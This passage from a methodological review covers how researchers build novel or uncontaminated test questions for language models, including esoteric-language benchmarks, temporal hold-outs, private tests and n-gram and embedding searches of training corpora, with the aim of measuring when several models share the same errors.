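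The project counts are a rough guide to training exposure. Sharma and Chopra first estimated that the rare languages had 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer projects than Python, and later revised this to between 340 and over 60,000 times fewer. The counts leave out tutorials, manuals and online discussions, which a model could also learn from. They also don't explain the differences in scores between the rare languages. The models did best on Befunge-98 and all scored zero on Whitespace, even though Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects. The paper nonetheless places Befunge-98 among the better-represented languages and Whitespace among the scarcest.

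In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra answer the objection that the languages are too difficult. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and contributed to new mathematical discoveries, so hard reasoning alone doesn't reduce scores to nearly zero. Models also do well in less common practical languages, such as Rust. When researchers made another reasoning task harder by adding layers, accuracy declined only gradually. Sharma and Chopra infer that scarce training data is the main cause of the low scores.

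The comparison with Rust is the most relevant, but Rust has variables, functions and readable commands, which Brainfuck lacks. Even someone who knew Brainfuck well would find it laborious to sort a list in it. Sharma and Chopra themselves describe the languages' deliberately strange design as more important than their rarity. They acknowledge that proving their explanation would require training models on different amounts of an artificial language while holding its complexity constant. Without that experiment, the gap is good evidence that something about these languages makes models fail, but it doesn't show whether the cause is lack of exposure or difficulty.

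One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and the software that runs the programs. This confirms that those problems are solvable, but not that newcomers to the languages would find them as easy as the Python versions.

### Comparing wrong programs

When every model fails nearly every problem, the models fail mostly the same problems even if they have nothing else in common. If two models each solve 2 of 80 problems, they must have at least 76 failures in common. To learn whether they share a prior, researchers need to compare what the models wrote. EsoLang-Bench sorts mistakes into programs that don't follow the language's grammar, programs that crash and programs that run but give the wrong output, but two models can make the same type of mistake without giving the same wrong answer.

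Suppose two models write Brainfuck programs to add 3 and 4. Brainfuck reads each digit as a character, and computers store the characters "3" and "4" as the numbers 51 and 52. A program that doesn't convert them adds 51 and 52 and prints character 103, which is "g". If both programs print "g", the models probably made the same mistake, but if one prints "g" and the other prints "34", they failed in different ways. Researchers can make this comparison automatically by running all the wrong programs on the same inputs. Blank outputs and programs that never finish should go in a separate category.

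This works only for programs that run. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs often did, but 70% to 100% of its attempts in the three other languages failed before running. Failed programs can still show a habit the models share. In Whitespace, all five models tended to include visible characters, such as an English introduction, in programs where any visible character is an error. Developers usually train models to present answers readably, so this habit may come from post-training rather than from anything the models read about Whitespace.

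### Reaching an unfamiliar language through Python

The low scores fit the view of Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, that models' coding ability "typically collapses" in unfamiliar programming languages. But in a June 2026 follow-up to EsoLang-Bench, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra found that the collapse depends heavily on what tools the models have. They gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. They left out Unlambda because its programs took too long to run.

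For each problem, an agent could test its program any number of times and submit up to three versions. The only feedback after each submission was how many of the six tests the program had passed.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
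| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored at most 6.2% on Brainfuck and 0% on Whitespace in the original study. It probably didn't see much more of either language in training between the two studies, so lack of exposure can't by itself explain the earlier scores. The ability to keep testing and revising programs must have accounted for much of the improvement.

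On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. They used this technique, called metaprogramming, without being told to. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two numbers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse code, whereas a single misplaced symbol can ruin a program written directly in Brainfuck.

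Sharma and colleagues then prohibited it. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, so part of the drop may come from losing its other uses. Python itself wasn't essential, though. When the agents could write generators only in JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

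A test of agreement can therefore look unfamiliar even when the underlying task is familiar. The problems were standard exercises, such as sorting a list, that models have seen many times in Python. Two agents that both work in Python could make the same mistake, such as mishandling negative numbers, because they learned the same standard solution. Both Brainfuck programs would then contain that mistake. The same thing could happen with Quorvath's tax code if agents turn the rules into a Python program. They would still have to read the new rules, but the rest of the work would be familiar.

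In a further experiment, the researchers gave weaker agents either written advice about the method or a small library of helper code, drawn mostly from Opus 4.6's work. The advice hardly helped. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, up from 5. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7. The library contained no solutions, but it would be a poor addition to a test of agreement because an error in it could end up in the work of every agent that used it.

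The follow-up doesn't report whether different agents made the same mistakes. With generators allowed, researchers couldn't measure this for the two strongest agents on Brainfuck, because GPT-5.4 failed only one problem. With generators prohibited, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 failed 51 and 53 of the 80 problems, so they failed at least 24 of the same ones. Researchers could run both agents' wrong programs for those problems and compare the outputs. They could also test agents that write their generators in different languages. If two agents made the same mistakes less often when one used Python and the other Rust than when both used the same language, the shared language would be a likely source of their agreement.

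The original problems and tests are now public, so later models may have trained on them. Sharma and Chopra plan to add at least 40 new private problems on November 1, 2026, and every six months after that.

### How quickly a new game stops being hard

ARC-AGI-3 goes further than a new programming language by putting players in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules, so they have to work out what to do by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the games. The best AI model scored 0.50% at the test's release in March 2026, according to the paper's April revision.

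That changed within months. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard software that connects models to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with different software that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

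A rise like this doesn't prove that the models had seen the games in training. Newer models may reason better in general, or their developers may have trained them on other games that call for similar exploration. GPT-6 Astra's two results also differ by 37 points, and training data can't explain that gap because the model was the same. The low score in March didn't prove that the games were entirely new either, because a model can be bad at a type of task it saw in training. Scores measure how hard a test is for a model at a given time, so researchers need other evidence to establish what was in its training corpus.

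The speed of this improvement still matters because tests of agreement need scores in the middle range. ARC-AGI-3 was too hard for this in March and, with the best software, too easy by September. Questions based on invented rules have an advantage because researchers can adjust their difficulty. If a model applies each rule of an invented tax code correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will correctly answer about 90% of questions with two rules, 70% of those with seven and 49% of those with fourteen. As models improve, researchers can combine more rules in each question.

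## Material that is unseen because it is recent or unpublished

Researchers can get questions that models haven't seen, without inventing a subject, by using a temporal hold-out, meaning material created after the models' training, such as a court ruling from last week. They can also use older material that nobody has published. In both cases, the familiar and novel questions can have the same form. For example, a test could ask the same kinds of questions about rulings from 2022 and rulings from last month.

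The prompt should include the ruling. Otherwise, a model answering a question about a recent event has to forecast it, and models in the forecasting studies described earlier mostly did no better than chance. But even a new ruling usually applies old law, which several models may have learned to misread in the same way.

### Forecasts for a period after every model's release

In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested whether familiarity with a kind of data still helps when the test data is new. They compared 13 time-series forecasters, which predict the next numbers in a sequence, such as daily visits to a web page. Four were classical statistical methods, three were machine-learning models trained separately on each dataset, and six were models pretrained on large collections of other sequences.

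Every forecast started on January 1, 2026, after the release of all six pretrained models, so none of them could have memorized the outcomes. The data formed seven groups from five domains. Wikipedia traffic supplied three groups, and weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates supplied one each. The main measure of error was the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of a simple forecast on earlier data

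The simple forecast repeats the last value, or the value from the same point in the previous cycle. A lower MASE is better.

| Data | Best classical method | Best pretrained model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia visits, weekly | 1.499 | 1.073 | 28.4% |
| Wikipedia visits, daily | 0.928 | 0.689 | 25.8% |
| Wikipedia visits, monthly | 0.746 | 0.620 | 16.9% |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.895 | 12.6% |
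| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.043 | 12.5% |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.155 | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.390 | No significant difference |

Pretrained models won in five of the seven groups. A classical method came first on electricity, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, the researchers could not distinguish any of the 13 forecasters from the others.

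They first checked whether repeating cycles or irregularity in the data explained where pretraining helped, and neither did. Weather had the strongest cycles but only a middling gain, while Wikipedia traffic had almost no cycles and still gained. Exchange rates were as irregular as Wikipedia traffic but showed no gain.

The models' training data fit the pattern better. The largest gain came from a version of TimesFM, and its developers say that most of the TimesFM training data is Wikipedia traffic, around 100 billion data points up to late 2023. To check whether Wikipedia traffic was simply easy for all pretrained models, the researchers ranked the six against each other on every sequence. They subtracted the average rank of the Chronos models, a rival family, from that of the TimesFM models. The difference was −0.53 on Wikipedia traffic and −0.09 on everything else, where a negative number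 means that TimesFM did better. Both families forecast the same sequences, so difficulty can't explain why TimesFM's lead was larger on Wikipedia.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe this effect as a modest association, not a demonstrated cause. If we picked one Wikipedia sequence and one other sequence at random, TimesFM's lead would be larger on the Wikipedia one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the domain made no difference. The finding depends on one training collection and one matching domain, and TimesFM could be better at Wikipedia traffic for some other reason.

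The 28% gain doesn't measure how much familiarity helped. Most of it wasn't specific to TimesFM, since Chronos-2 had 26% less error than the best classical method on the same weekly data. Developers disclose their training collections only in summary, so Chronos-2 may have trained on Wikipedia traffic too. On monthly traffic, Chronos-2 did about as well as TimesFM, which fits the familiarity explanation less well.

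### From sequences of numbers to language models

The study measured accuracy, not agreement, and its models don't process language. Its findings would apply to a multi-model system only if language models carried habits over from familiar kinds of text to new examples, several models shared those habits, and the habits produced matching mistakes as well as better answers.

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) provide some evidence that language models keep agreeing on newer material. They asked 15 models from five developers to rate 885 statements about economics, using five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Panels of economists had judged the same statements between 2011 and 2026. Pairs of models gave the same answer 72% of the time on statements from 2011 to 2018, and 66% of the time on statements from 2024 to 2026. Over the whole period, pairs of models matched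 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists. Models from different developers matched almost as often as models from the same developer.

The models matched each other more often than the economists did partly because they used fewer of the options. They chose "agree" about 60% of the time and almost never chose "strongly agree". Two models choosing options at the models' average rates would match about 44% of the time by chance, compared with about 28% for two economists. The models still matched about 26 percentage points more often than chance, while the economists exceeded chance by only 11 points.

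The newer models could have trained on discussions of many of the statements from 2024 to 2026, so these statements are not a true temporal hold-out. The economists' own disagreement also seems to matter more than the date. Agreement between models fell from 79.6% on the least disputed third of the statements to 61.0% on the most disputed third, a much larger drop than the one over time. Gürdal and Torul looked at two older models around their training cutoffs and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose significantly just after the cutoff, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not. Recent material may therefore be a harder test for some models in a multi-model system than for others.

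Models with the same cutoff date don't necessarily agree more. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models gave to companies' earnings calls. The OpenAI and Mistral models both had a cutoff of October 2023, and the correlation between their scores was 0.62. Their average correlation with a Google model whose cutoff was fifteen months later was also 0.62. This is only one pair of models, and a shared cutoff is a poor measure of shared training data, because two datasets can overlap a lot or very little whether or not they end on the same date.

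### Finding out when a model's knowledge ends

A temporal hold-out is only as reliable as its start date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that a model has no later information. A published date may cover only pretraining, not the data collected later for post-training. Some developers publish no date at all.

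Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't reliably establish the date. GPT-4o usually answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, which fit its stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, November 15. They caution that this may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI stated a cutoff of July 2024 for another of its models, GPT-OSS-120B, but the model itself gave September 2021, and its answers to dated questions became much worse for dates after September 2023.

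*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses financial news to measure a model's cutoff. It has 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, 9,000 in all. A model answers each question three times without source material, and the researchers calculate its accuracy for each month. If accuracy falls significantly, they fit a line that starts level, slopes downward and then levels off.

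Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% on questions up to March 2025, then falls steadily to 30% in August and stays there. The model's knowledge starts to decline after March, but its measured boundary is August. The researchers repeat the calculation on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much the boundary moves. They call the boundary "tight" if the middle 90% of the estimates span six months or less, so even a tight estimate can be wrong by several months.

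A low score after the boundary also doesn't rule out some exposure. A model that knows one later fact in fifty and guesses the rest will score 26.5%, compared with 25% for pure guessing. With 200 questions in a month, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a 1.5-point difference would be too small to detect. Those few facts could be the same ones that other models learned.

Paleka and colleagues recommend the release date as a safer limit, because a model can't have trained on events that happened after its developer finished it. In a multi-model system, the limit is the newest model's release date. If three models came out in March, June and August, only material from after August is new to all three.

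### How later information gets in anyway

A company can give a chatbot new information without retraining its model. Commercial chatbots often include hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in each conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Claude's website mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A company may also replace the model behind a product with a newer one. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a fixed version of the model through a programming interface and writing the system prompt themselves.

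Web search is a bigger problem because it can give every model the same answer. Restricting the search to earlier dates doesn't reliably help. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to pages from January to September 2024, one result highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Pages can change without getting a new date, and a search engine may rank old pages highly because of what happened later. Even a perfect date filter would let several models read the same page and repeat its mistakes. It is best to test agreement with search off and any necessary documents in the prompt.

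The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Suppose researchers in 2025 use the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" because its answer is already known. A "yes" could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had similar flaws. Several models could use the same clue and seem to have reached the answer independently. Researchers can prevent this by using only questions whose answers would be known by the test date whatever happened.

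Training data can include predictions about an event that happened after the data was collected. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI system would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Models trained after the betting began but before the result could have learned the crowd's forecast and its reasoning. If they all repeat that forecast, their agreement comes from a shared source, even though none of them could have known the result.

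Many new events also follow old patterns. A model that knows a central bank has left its interest rate unchanged at most meetings can predict the same decision next time. Li and colleagues try to choose facts that are hard to infer from earlier information, but a test of agreement can use the pattern. Researchers could compare the mistakes models share about the bank's usual decisions with those they share about its unexpected ones, as they would for ordinary and unusual rules in an invented tax code.

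### Commissioning a private test

Private questions don't need to be recent, but someone has to write them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known early example, GSM1k, which was built at Scale AI to test whether models had memorized GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,205 remained after these and other checks.

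The researchers also tested whether GSM8k and GSM1k were alike. When people saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. So if a model did worse on GSM1k, the reason was probably not that its problems were harder.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the private set, and models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Their developers may have removed GSM8k from the training data, or the models may have learned to solve such problems even if they had memorized some. The researchers lean towards the second explanation.

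The procedure used to match GSM1k to GSM8k would work well for comparing agreement on familiar and novel questions, though the study measured only accuracy. Only the individual problems in GSM1k are new, because its arithmetic and style are as familiar as those of GSM8k.

A current example is M-GATE, a private test of 30 languages from the language-services company RWS. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports results for 53 models from 13 providers. For one task, professional linguists wrote sentences that depend on rules that English lacks, checked one another's work and kept the sentences that were hardest for models. The task was to classify each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. The best score was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

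Even though the sentences were private, the models tended to make the same kind of mistake, accepting ungrammatical sentences rather than rejecting correct ones. Burkert and colleagues think this is partly because native speakers often make many of these grammatical errors, so the errors are common in training data. If so, writing new sentences doesn't remove the shared prior.

M-GATE would need changes before it could measure error agreement, because its yes-or-no questions allow only one wrong answer. Asking which word is wrong would let models make different mistakes. The researchers would also need to stop selecting the hardest sentences, because choosing questions that current models fail makes those models more likely to fail together.

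### Leaks and the loss of outside checks

Testing a commercial model reveals even private questions, such as those about invented tax codes, to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues believed companies typically didn't train on such questions, but kept some problems in reserve in case this was wrong. Burkert and colleagues ask companies not to keep the questions or train on them, but some companies don't offer this option. M-GATE also doesn't replace its questions regularly, so exposure builds up with each round of testing.

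The providers don't receive the answers, which limits the damage. But a developer could ask another model to answer the questions and then train on its responses. If several developers did this with the same model, their models could all pick up its mistakes.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test or checking the answer key for mistakes that would look like shared errors. M-GATE publishes its methods, its scores and some example questions, but outsiders can't inspect the questions behind a score. The owners of a private test could reduce this problem by publishing which option each model chose on each numbered question. Anyone could then calculate error agreement without seeing the questions, although they would still have to trust the key. Scale AI instead promised to release all the GSM1k problems by June 2025.

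A rolling test replaces its questions regularly, so it can publish the old ones. FinCutBench works this way, with a new set planned for each month. The questions lose their novelty once developers train on them, and results from different months are hard to compare because the questions differ. A monthly schedule also encourages researchers to have AI models write the questions. In FinCutBench, 70 of every 200 questions come from research reports, and an AI system writes these. Three experts reviewed 126 questions from GPT-6.1-Sol, and at least two experts approved each one. But people may miss clues that models can use, as the experiment with invented concepts suggested.

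Using unpublished archives avoids AI-written questions, and researchers have checked one archive against the published training data of OLMo-2. An unpublished letter can still describe events covered by other sources in a model's training data, so its subject isn't necessarily new to the model.

### Publishing questions that models can't learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to publish a test without publishing the text of its questions. The proposal relies on a difference between training a language model and using one. Training requires the words themselves, because the model learns to predict them. When a model answers a question, it first converts the words into lists of numbers and stores many of these in a cache. It can then write its answer from the cache without going back to the words.

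Test creators would run each question through a widely used model, called the anchor model, and save its cache and one more list of numbers from near the end of the network. They would publish these numbers and the correct answers. Anyone could load the numbers into the anchor model and see how it answers, but developers would have no question text to train on. To test a different model, researchers would first have to translate the numbers into the form that model uses.

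Al-Lawati and colleagues require that the original question be impractical to recover, that a model answer about as it would from the text, and that the numbers be translatable for other models. None of these requirements is certain to be met. Researchers have reconstructed text from the caches of some models, though the attack works much less well on many newer designs. Translation can introduce errors that build up over a long answer. Readers also couldn't inspect the questions, so they would have only indirect checks that the published numbers test what the creators intended.

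The files would also be large. For Llama 2 7B, a cache of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,200 questions of 45 tokens each, takes about 50 gigabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues say that compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes with little effect on the answers. The method works only for Transformer models, which include most current language models. It suits single questions better than conversations or tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next. Companies whose interfaces accept only text would also have to add a way to load the cache.

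The anchor model creates a further problem for a test of agreement, because every other model would receive a translation of the anchor model's reading of the question instead of the question itself. If the anchor model misread a clause in an invented tax code, the same misreading could reach all the models and make their errors match. Researchers could check for this by preparing the questions with two different anchor models and seeing whether the same mistakes appear with both.

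## Measuring overlap when the training data can be searched

Inventing rules or keeping questions private makes overlap with training data less likely, but researchers still need to check for it. They can search for it directly only with an open-corpus model, meaning one whose developer has published the training data. Even then the search is hard, because a corpus can hold trillions of words and may contain a question in different wording or another language.

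### Matching the words of a question

The simplest check is an exact substring search, which looks for a string of characters anywhere in the corpus. Reading the whole corpus for every question would take too long, so researchers first build an index. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an index 44% the size of the text, compared with about six times for an earlier tool, infini-gram. They used it to make 46 terabytes of text searchable, and can count the occurrences of a phrase in seconds.

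To measure overlap, they cut each test question into pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word:

overlap = pieces found in the corpus / all pieces

Xu and colleagues call a question "clean" if its overlap is below 20% and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. An AI judge found that only 1% to 3% of the dirty questions were false alarms. These were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue. The search misses any copy with small changes, even in capitalization, and they did not estimate how many it missed.

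Many developers search for n-grams instead, which are sequences of n words or tokens. A text of w words contains w − n + 1 n-word sequences. For example, the question "How much tax does a parent of two earning 150 orvs owe?", about the invented country Quorvath from earlier, has 12 words and therefore eight 5-word sequences. If the only similar page in the corpus contains the question "How much tax does a parent pay?", it shares two of those sequences, "how much tax does a" and "much tax does a parent", so the overlap is 2/8, or 25%.

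This 25% overlap is harmless because the page has nothing to do with Quorvath. A reworded copy of the question would matter much more, but the same search can miss it. For example, a page containing "Someone with two children makes 150 orvs. What is the tax bill?" shares no 5-word sequence with the original, so its overlap is zero.

The length of the sequences also affects the result. The table gives the overlap for three possible copies of the Quorvath question.

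| Search | Exact copy | Copy with 160 orvs instead of 150 | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-character pieces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5-word sequences | 100% | 63% | 0% |
| 8-word sequences | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 13-word sequences | No result | No result | No result |

The last row has no results because a 12-word question contains no 13-word sequence. Developers commonly use 13-word sequences, following GPT-3. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which documents an open training dataset, describes a typical procedure. The dataset's developers convert the benchmark text to lowercase, remove common words such as "the", cut the rest into 13-word sequences and discard standard exam instructions. Removing common words helps the search ignore small differences in phrasing, but it makes short questions even shorter.

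Researchers also disagree about how much overlap should count. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) flags a question if it shares a single 13-word sequence with the training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flag a question only if more than 30% of its 8-word sequences match and the correct answer also appears.

Weighting by rarity reduces false alarms from ordinary phrases. A typical weight for a sequence is

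weight = log₁₀[D / (d + 1)]

where D is the number of documents in the corpus and d is the number that contain the sequence. Suppose that the corpus has a million documents, that "how much tax does a" occurs in 9,999 of them and "much tax does a parent" in 99, and that the other six sequences occur in none. The weights are then 2, 4 and six times 6, and the weighted overlap is (2 + 4)/(2 + 4 + 36), or 14% instead of 25%. Rarity also suggests a quick first check for an invented domain, which is to search for its made-up words, such as "Quorvath".

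*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes a search that combines several of these ideas. When an 8-gram matches, it extends the match token by token, gives rare sequences more weight and requires a closer match for short questions. The developers compared all their training data with 208 benchmarks. Most of the matches they removed were nearly exact copies, and they state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

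### Finding reworded copies

To find reworded copies, researchers use embeddings to compare the meanings of texts. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here a and b are the embeddings of the two texts. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method on the published training data of Olmo 3. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that differ in wording from a test problem but teach a model how to solve it. They took the most similar 0.1% of training examples for each programming problem and had an AI judge examine some of them. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 60% to 85% were duplicates. A cut-off of 0.8 without a judge would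 therefore flag many pairs that aren't duplicates, and it would also miss duplicates with lower scores.

The judge also made mistakes when checked against human labels. It identified at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of a looser type of duplicate among problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs labeled as non-duplicates.

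Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate for at least 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. When they ran the confirmed pairs through several developers' published methods for removing test material, no single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Many of the MBPP duplicates may not be copies. For example, one exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written independently.

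Embedding searches take a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors for 260 gigabytes of text. At that speed, the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues indexed would take almost a year. Spiesberger's team therefore searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a random 1% of its pretraining data. If five pretraining documents contained a copy of a question, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

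### Translated copies

A word search in the original language will usually miss a translated question, because translation changes nearly every word. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that standard embedding searches also missed translated questions, and that training on them raised scores considerably.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and then tested them on the English originals. All four improved as the share of translated questions rose. Mistral's accuracy went from 57.7% with no translated questions to 69.0% with all of them, while Qwen's rose only from 55.3% to 58.1%. They did not train a comparison group on Arabic versions of other questions, so some of the gain could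 come from practice with the format. On a second test, which supplies a passage with each question, the results were mixed, and Mistral did much worse after training on all the translations.

Translated copies of test questions may become more common as developers use machine translation to produce training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a corpus that its developers translated into 36 languages and released without removing benchmark questions. If an English source page contained a test question, the corpus could contain it in dozens of languages. Researchers can translate their questions into the corpus's main languages and search for each version, or search with embeddings designed to be similar for a text and its translation.

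### One developer's checks

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe the checks that the carmaker Xpeng ran on a small model for robots and vehicles. They compared the pretraining data with benchmark questions using 5-word sequences weighted by rarity, and gave each pair of question and document a score:

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

The search kept pairs that scored above 0.3 for further checks. A pair counted as contaminated if its score was at least 0.8 or its answer overlap was at least 0.5, and people or special rules decided borderline cases. The harmless page about a parent's tax would score about 0.75 × 0.14, or 0.11, so the search would discard it.

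This score suits a test of accuracy better than a test of agreement. Suppose a web page contains the whole Quorvath question but gives the answer as 14 instead of 36. If nothing on the page matches the correct answer, the page scores 0.75, just under the cut-off, yet several models could learn the same mistake from it. For a test of agreement, researchers should flag any page that contains the question, whatever answer it gives. Such pages may be common, since 11% to 30% of the dirty questions that Xu and colleagues found, depending on the corpus, appeared without the correct answer.

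Yang and colleagues also compared embeddings, applying a cut-off of 0.8, then an AI judge and a human check. They did this only for the post-training instructions, not for the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, so they could have missed reworded questions there.

After removing the flagged questions, they found that the model's scores changed by at most 2.3 points on the eight benchmarks they list. They conclude that contamination had little effect on their results. But any reworded questions that the search missed stayed in the "clean" set, which would make the effect look smaller. A small change in one model's accuracy also doesn't rule out a larger change in how often several models make the same mistake.

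### The same question at three levels

All these searches look for the test question. Finding overlap in the rules or in the form of the task takes different searches.

| Level | What to look for in the Quorvath example | Suitable search |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The 12-word question, reworded or translated copies, and its answer | Word sequences, then embeddings |
| The rules | "Each child adds 3 to the tax", or any document about Quorvath's taxes | Made-up names, and key terms that occur close together |
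| The form | Problems that ask someone to apply tax bands to an income | Embeddings or a classifier, run on a sample of the corpus |

The 12-word question doesn't include the rule that each child adds 3 to the tax, so a document could state the rule in full and still have zero overlap with the question. To find such a document, researchers might search for "child", "adds" and "tax" close together. The original infini-gram can do this efficiently, but the smaller index cannot.

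Tax problems are common in textbooks, so a search for the form of the task will almost certainly find matches in the training data. Researchers should estimate how common such problems are instead of claiming there are none.

Training on some questions from a test can also help a model with the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the half it had trained on. Training on material that was only similar made little difference. Accuracy on a related benchmark didn't improve either, but the model scored close to chance on it, so it is a weak comparison.

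In a more realistic version, reworded copies made up 5% of the training examples, and accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than without them. Even 5% of the training data is a lot for one test, but the result suggests that researchers should search for every question their program has generated about Quorvath, including those they don't plan to use.

### An archive checked sentence by sentence

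*Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede et al., November 2025) reports an unusually thorough check of an archive against a model's training data. The study tested whether language models could suggest plausible events to fill gaps in the historical record, which required history that was not in the models' training data. The archive was a collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought, from the early 1700s to modern times. Some of it had appeared in print, but it also included interviews and trial transcripts that had never circulated widely.

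The researchers searched for every sentence of the archive in all the published training data of OLMo-2, and added up the matches for each document:

matches = total number of (sentence, training document) pairs in which the training document contains the sentence

Documents with at least 100 matches were labeled "seen" and removed. There were 4,499 of them, just over a fifth of the archive.

Sui and colleagues consider this a cautious policy, because it probably removed some documents that the model hadn't seen. A common sentence such as "Thank you very much" could produce 100 matches by itself. But the threshold can also miss documents that are in the training data. If the training data contained one complete copy of a letter with 60 different sentences, the letter would have only 60 matches and count as unseen. Longer documents have more chances to reach 100, and the "seen" documents were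 on average about three and a half times as long as the others. A test of agreement would be safer if it used the share of a document's sentences that appear in the corpus and ignored very common sentences.

The researchers then checked the labels against the model's behavior. They took 500 "seen" and 500 "unseen" documents, gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of each and had it write the next 25. They compared the words it used with those in the real text, giving more weight to distinctive words. Average similarity was 0.301 for the "seen" documents and 0.278 for the "unseen" ones, and the gap was largest right after the 20 sentences it was given. This is consistent with the model remembering some of the text, but the difference is small, and documents that others have reprinted or quoted may be easier to predict.

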